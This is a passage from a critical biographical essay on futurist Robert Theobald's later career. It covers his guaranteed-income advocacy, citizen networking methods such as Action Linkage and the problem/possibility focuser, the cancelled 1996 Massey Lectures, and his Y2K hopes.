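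The administration also had to answer Hazlitt's question about incentives. In February 1970 Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the federal anti-poverty office, presented early results from a New Jersey experiment that paid poor families a negative income tax. Kornbluh (2004) recounts in *If The Goods Have Ceased to be Urgent, Where is the Fraud?* that Rumsfeld told reporters there was no sign of people working less.

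That was too optimistic. Fuller results from New Jersey and three later experiments showed that husbands did cut their hours, though by less than a tenth on average, and that wives cut theirs by a larger percentage. These cuts fell far short of the wholesale idleness that Hazlitt predicted. But none of the experiments tried a rate as high as Theobald's 90%, so they can't show how people would have responded to BES.

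Other American writers had proposed separating income from work before Theobald did. The economist George Stigler suggested a negative income tax in 1946, and John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) for loosening the tie between income and production. Friedman's book appeared in 1962, a year before *Free Men and Free Markets*. By the spring of 1968, more than a thousand economists had signed a statement calling for a national system of income guarantees, with Tobin and Galbraith among its organisers.

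Theobald's documented influence was on the public debate. *The Triple Revolution* brought the guaranteed income to the attention of the White House and the press in 1964, and two years later the US Chamber of Commerce invited him to present his plan at a symposium alongside Friedman and Tobin. Peel included him in her report for Congress, but she noted that his premise "differs radically" from those of the others. They proposed ways to help a poor minority, and their plans did not depend on the prediction that jobs were about to disappear.

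## Citizen networks and community futures work, 1968 to 1999

Theobald supported a guaranteed income for the rest of his life, but from about 1968 he spent less time on national policy. He had come to think that large reforms would have to wait until many more people saw the world, and their own interests, differently.

In *June 1998 communique*, an email to supporters, Theobald (1998) explained why he thought the 1960s had changed so little. There had been plenty of meetings and a lot of good thinking, he wrote, but audiences treated people like him as the "clowns of the culture" and enjoyed listening because they assumed that life would go on as before. He wrote this thirty years later, so it may be tidier than his reasons at the time. Falling unemployment probably mattered too, since it had made his economic warnings less urgent.

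### From growth to "enough"

The first book of this period was *An Alternative Future for America* (1968). Silha, who read it in 1970, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor that it warned of a police state, environmental collapse and widening inequality unless Americans stopped making material growth their main goal. The second edition, *An Alternative Future for America II* (Theobald, 1970), was a collection of essays and speeches. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the novel *Teg's 1994* imagined people achieving a better outcome by adopting alternative technologies.

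In *Conference on Rural America*, his speech at Crookston, Theobald (1976) described four ways of thinking about the future. Optimists such as the futurist Herman Kahn expected growth to continue and eventually make the poor rich. Pessimists such as the Club of Rome, which had warned of limits to growth, expected collapse. Romantics thought everything would work out if people became nicer. Theobald disagreed with all three and argued for a fourth view, that people now had to manage the Earth deliberately, whether or not they wanted to. He thought optimists and pessimists both encouraged idleness, because nobody needs to act if the future is already settled.

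Theobald wanted Americans to replace the idea that more is always better with the idea of "enough". Each person would have to decide what was enough, since nobody knows another person's needs. He also wondered whether the recession of 1973 to 1975 had happened partly because people were choosing to buy less, though most economists blame it on the jump in oil prices and on tight money. His question shows how the guaranteed income fitted into his new thinking. If people buy less, employers need fewer workers, so a country that wants to consume less needs some other way to distribute income. This argument doesn't depend on computers taking the jobs. One difficulty with it is that a smaller economy has less income to share out.

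Theobald also wanted more decisions made locally, and he acknowledged the main objection. He told the Crookston audience that Washington had taken over many decisions because local majorities had neglected everyone else, and he gave the busing of schoolchildren to end racial segregation as an example. He answered that people would have to grow up and live by honesty, responsibility, humility, love and respect for mystery. He thought checks and balances should come from personal leadership and discussion.

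That was a big change from 1966, when he had wanted a constitutional right to an income because he didn't trust officials to behave well. A minority mistreated by a town council needs access to a court, and better values among the majority are a poor substitute. Theobald never seems to have explained why local power needed fewer legal limits than federal power.

His best-known later book, *The Rapids of Change* (1987), was about what he called social entrepreneurship, meaning practical efforts by citizens to change their institutions. The title compares social change to white water, which can frighten or exhilarate people.

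### Spokane and other places

The Spokesman-Review reported that "the two friends", apparently Theobald and Robert Stilger, organised nearly 30 environmental seminars for Expo '74, the world's fair on the environment held in Spokane in 1974. In the same year Theobald and Stilger founded Northwest Regional Facilitators, a non-profit organisation that Stilger ran for the next two decades. By 1997 it was providing housing and other services to people on low incomes. The two men also worked on Future Spokane, presumably a citizens' planning project, in the 1980s. The newspaper does not say what the seminars or Future Spokane achieved.

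Friends held a memorial service in Spokane two weeks after Theobald's death. In *Opening Words of Robert Theobald's Memorial Celebration*, Virnig (1999) introduced the messages people had sent from around the world. A biography published with them lists much of his consulting work. It switches to the first person at one point, so Theobald probably wrote at least some of it.

Many of the jobs were for public bodies. He advised Nebraska's banking department from 1984 to 1986, when many banks were failing, and worked on a set of goals for Louisville, a vision project for Louisiana and a review of family law in Oregon. He also helped a major oil company plan as far ahead as 2020. Although he was a critic of growth, this work fit his belief that people should work with those they disagree with.

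### Action Linkage

In the 1980s Theobald coordinated Action Linkage, a national network of people working for social change, from Wickenburg. The biography, which is probably his own CV, dates the network's founding to 1968 and calls it the first general-purpose networking system in the United States, which is a large claim to accept from such a source.

Theobald's earlier books had presented computers as a threat to jobs, but in his later work he had high hopes for them as a way to connect such people and help them organise. By 1970 he was writing that a "communications era" was replacing the industrial one, and in the 1980s he thought personal computers could pool the opinions of very many people. A friend's message to his memorial service recalled the "computer parties" of the 1970s, when she was at New Mexico State University.

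Theobald explained his methods in about 1985, as guest co-editor of issue 9 of *In Context*, a magazine about humane and sustainable culture. He had already worked with the magazine's editor and others to write *At the Crossroads*, published in 1984 to mark twenty years since *The Triple Revolution*.

Theobald argued in his article that many people had already changed their private values but were not acting on them at work or in their communities. They felt alone and had few examples to follow. He suggested four remedies: open space meetings, the problem/possibility focuser, a people-linkage system, and work with local newspapers and cable television to make these private changes visible.

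For Theobald, an open space meeting was one where people could safely say unpopular things and had to listen to those they disagreed with. He quoted a participant who had misunderstood this, who was interested in other people's views but hoped they had learned from the "facts" he told them. The name now usually refers to a more specific method, developed by the consultant Harrison Owen, in which participants write the agenda when they arrive.

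### The problem/possibility focuser

The focuser was a document that set out a disputed public question in four parts. Here is how it might deal with the choice between a guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs. The example is only an illustration and does not come from Theobald:

- **Agreements:** Both sides want to prevent destitution, and both think existing welfare programmes serve poor people badly.
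- **Disagreements:** They disagree about facts, such as how many people would stop working if they had an income anyway, and whether government can find useful work for everyone. They also disagree about whether someone who could work but refuses should be paid.
- **Scenarios:** Employers might go on needing most workers, or they might need very few. Government might offer jobs, an income or both.
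- **Resources:** A group could read the results of the income experiments and the records of the Works Progress Administration, which employed about 8.5 million Americans between 1935 and 1943.

Separating the disagreements is useful because evidence can narrow a dispute about how many people would stop working, but no experiment can settle whether people who refuse to work deserve an income. Theobald recognised that people differ about human nature and ways of thinking as well as facts, but he expected most of these differences to shrink. He reported a growing feeling that once people understand reality, their next steps are "largely determined". This is too hopeful, because a landlord and a tenant can both understand a rent rise and still want opposite things.

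The method also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the document, since the author decides which scenarios count as realistic. In his speech at Crookston, for example, Theobald laid out four views of the future and then explained why three of them were wrong.

In the same speech he called the Humphrey-Hawkins bill, which would have guaranteed everyone a job, "the most disastrous idea that has yet been promulgated" for American freedom. He offered a guaranteed income as the only realistic alternative. This was exactly the kind of argument that the focuser was supposed to replace. (Congress passed the bill in 1978 after removing the guarantee.)

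### The people-linkage system

The people-linkage system was a register of Action Linkage members who could help communities and other groups. It worked like this:

1. A member signed a covenant promising to work in ways from which everyone could gain, and agreed not to push a particular view while doing this work.
2. The member wrote a 200-word self-description, listed the services on offer and the pay expected, and chose one or more of four categories: community, global, communications or a specialist subject.
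3. A group that wanted help contacted a coordinator, who searched the computer records and sent descriptions of suitable people. The two sides then made their own arrangements.
4. The client had to write a "tough and honest" assessment, which later clients could read. The member could reply to it.
5. The member paid the network 25% of the earnings.

The file held at most five assessments, and each new one replaced an old one. This let people recover from early mistakes, and the system resembles the ratings on today's freelancing websites. But one unfair assessment would make up a fifth of a member's record, and a member could erase a serious failure by completing five more jobs. The 25% fee was also easy to avoid, because a town that had met a good adviser could arrange the next job with them privately.

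Theobald used abortion to explain the rule against pushing a view. A member should take neither side and try to show that both were thinking about the question in an outdated way. He had tried something similar at Crookston, where he called abortion a disaster and then told its opponents that they therefore had to support birth control for everyone. Birth control for everyone might well have reduced unwanted pregnancies, but his argument left open whether a woman who was already pregnant should be allowed an abortion, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

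The system was only starting when he described it, so the article has no results to report.

### Can a minority tip a culture?

Theobald's methods depended on a theory about how cultures change. He wrote in *In Context* that once a certain percentage of a group shares a new outlook, the rest adopt it surprisingly quickly. He supported this with S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and level off.

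Many successful innovations, from hybrid maize to mobile phones, have spread along such a curve. But people draw the curve after an innovation has succeeded. Most new ideas never reach the steep part, and no one can use the curve to predict which ones will.

An experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018 provides better evidence. They paid people in small online groups to agree on a name for a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added members who always used a different one. When these members made up about a quarter of the group, they won over most of the others, but smaller minorities did not.

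By coincidence, Theobald gave the same proportion in his 1998 letter, where he wrote that there was "hard evidence" that some 25% of people in rich countries believed fundamental change was needed. He was probably thinking of surveys by the sociologist Paul Ray, which had put about 24% of American adults in a group Ray called "cultural creatives".

The two figures describe different situations. Centola's minority all wanted the same name, never gave in, and asked the others to give up nothing of value. People who say in a survey that society must change may want quite different changes, and some people lose a lot when an economy changes.

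Theobald's own figures are also hard to reconcile with the theory. At Crookston he cited a poll in which 51% of Americans felt they had begun to change their way of life. This was a different question from the one behind his 25%, but if half the country had really started to change by 1976, the culture should have tipped long before 1998.

Theobald explained the delay by saying that people who wanted change did not know how many others agreed with them. This does happen, and social scientists have used it to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989, after years in which few people dared to criticise them. In such cases, letting people discover each other can change things quickly, which was the purpose of Theobald's meetings. But most Americans could already criticise consumerism safely, and their mortgages and jobs were probably a bigger obstacle than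 not knowing how many others agreed with them.

### Ashby's law

The article also claimed that systems theory had "proved" that a system cannot work unless its government is more complex than the system itself. Theobald concluded that everybody should take part in governing.

He probably had in mind the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. If a controller faces *D* disturbances and has *R* responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 3, and it would need 12 responses to produce the same good outcome every time.

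The law requires the controller to have enough different responses, but the controller doesn't have to be more complex than the whole system. A thermostat is far simpler than the house and the weather, but it works because it only has to control the temperature.

The law gives some support to Theobald's case for local decisions, because a single office in Washington cannot have a different response ready for every town and so will treat different towns the same way. But the law does not specify who should have the extra variety of responses. It could be mayors, specialists or businesses. In a flood, a crowd that takes a month to agree may have fewer usable responses than one experienced engineer. Theobald's more modest conclusion, that as many people as possible should have the information and skills to take part, is sensible and does not need proof from systems theory.

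### What the work achieved

Most of the testimony about Theobald's influence comes from friends and people who attended his events, and some of it is specific. Jane Schwager wrote that a dinner with him had been a "seminal moment" in designing Sydney Leadership, a training programme in Australia. A woman in Winnipeg said his frameworks had helped her bring ideas about community resilience to city and provincial officials. These messages show that he influenced what people did next, but they were written to a dying man or in his memory, so they were unlikely to include criticism.

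Clive Hulett, a correspondent who had followed Theobald's efforts for about a year, wrote more frankly that he was "disappointed by my inertia" and suspected that most people had been the same.

According to his biography, *The Encyclopedia of the Future* ranked Theobald seventh among living futurists, and he received a New Options Book Award for 1987. These honours reflect his reputation, but they do not show that any community made better decisions because of him. The best evidence of that would be a comparison between places that used his methods and similar places that did not. Failing that, a record of decisions that a meeting changed would help.

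Theobald made such evidence harder to collect. He believed that "one can either get social change or one can get credit for it", so his colleagues had good reason not to record who had done what. His 1998 letter asked for a volunteer historian or archivist, which suggests that he regretted the lack of records.

### The cancelled Massey Lectures

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) chose Theobald to give the 1996 Massey Lectures, an annual radio series whose earlier speakers included Martin Luther King and John Kenneth Galbraith. His subject was to be the future of work. He put his drafts on the internet and revised them using readers' comments, according to the publisher's description of *Reworking Success*, the book that came out of the lectures.

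The CBC never broadcast the lectures. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Massey Lectures* explains that Theobald and the producers could not agree on a final manuscript. Some accounts say Theobald declined the invitation, but his own biography says it was cancelled. His publisher also wrote that "the lectures were cancelled at the 11th hour". The CBC therefore probably made the final decision, though Theobald may have prompted it by refusing to make changes.

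A newspaper columnist reported that the producers thought the material too weak for the series. Elizabeth Renzetti repeated this in her July 1997 review of *Reworking Success* for *Quill and Quire*, and largely agreed with the producers. She found the book more exhortation than argument. She said it covered crucial issues too quickly in its 119 pages and described a better society without explaining how to get there. She quoted Theobald's request that readers listen to the "music" behind his thinking rather than the individual words.

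Westhues (1997), in *Review of Robert Theobald, Reworking Success*, was much more favourable. He praised the opening history, which divides the years since 1945 into happy consumption up to 1973 and making do afterwards. He also liked the discussion of what people could do if the economy needed less of their labour. In the rest of the book, Theobald argues for finding common ground and for replacing central bureaucracy with local control.

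Both reviewers could be right, since a good short history can lead to thin proposals. Renzetti's criticism is the more serious for a book about decision-making. By then Theobald had worked with communities for more than twenty years, and readers could reasonably expect to learn which methods had worked and which had failed.

*Reworking Success* also repeated his old forecast, warning that without a rapid change of direction, technology would "deprive many people of the possibility of earning a living". American unemployment was then just under 5%, lower than in 1963. The Spokesman-Review reported that Canadian radio producers who heard his thirty-year-old tapes thought they were new. The paper took this as a sign that his message was timeless, but it also suggests that his message had changed little.

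### Australia and the year 2000

Australians gave the lectures a better reception. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation broadcast them nationally, and the book reached No. 8 on the best-seller list during Theobald's five-week tour in 1997, which he made between his cancer diagnosis and a nine-hour operation. Unemployment in Australia was over 8%, which may help explain why a book about the shortage of work sold better there than in the United States. He returned several times in the next two years and published two more books there. His supporters set up an organisation called Reworking Tomorrow, whose project Australia Connects publicised local groups already trying to shape their own futures.

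By June 1998 Theobald was more hopeful than he had been since the 1960s. In his letter, he announced another Australian tour for September and October and a plan to link small discussion groups across North America by satellite, video, radio and the web. He thought the groups had to be very small so that everyone could speak.

Theobald expected the Y2K computer problem to set off the change. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. He wrote that people would see how brittle their technological culture was, and that this could cause panic or make them understand the need for transformation. He and Stilger were already running Resilient Communities, a project to help places cope with disruption. In 1999 he also made a satellite video series that covered Y2K among other subjects.

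Some people did prepare locally. In October 1999 a man in Ashland, Oregon, tested folding triangular placards meant to help neighbours in a crisis. He tried them in several neighbourhoods, a retirement community and a mobile home park. He said Theobald was the first to see their potential.

The date passed with only minor failures. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and experts still disagree about how much of that was necessary. The shock that Theobald was counting on did not come, and most people went back to trusting their computers. Preparing for an emergency had given neighbours a good reason to meet, but no particular reason to want a different economy. Theobald had died five weeks before the date.

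In his last days, Theobald and Stilger founded an organisation, NewStories, to continue their work, and Stilger decided to leave Northwest Regional Facilitators. NewStories' *The Healing Century* still includes the text of a speech Theobald gave to the Ontario Arts Council in early 1998, a few months after his operation.
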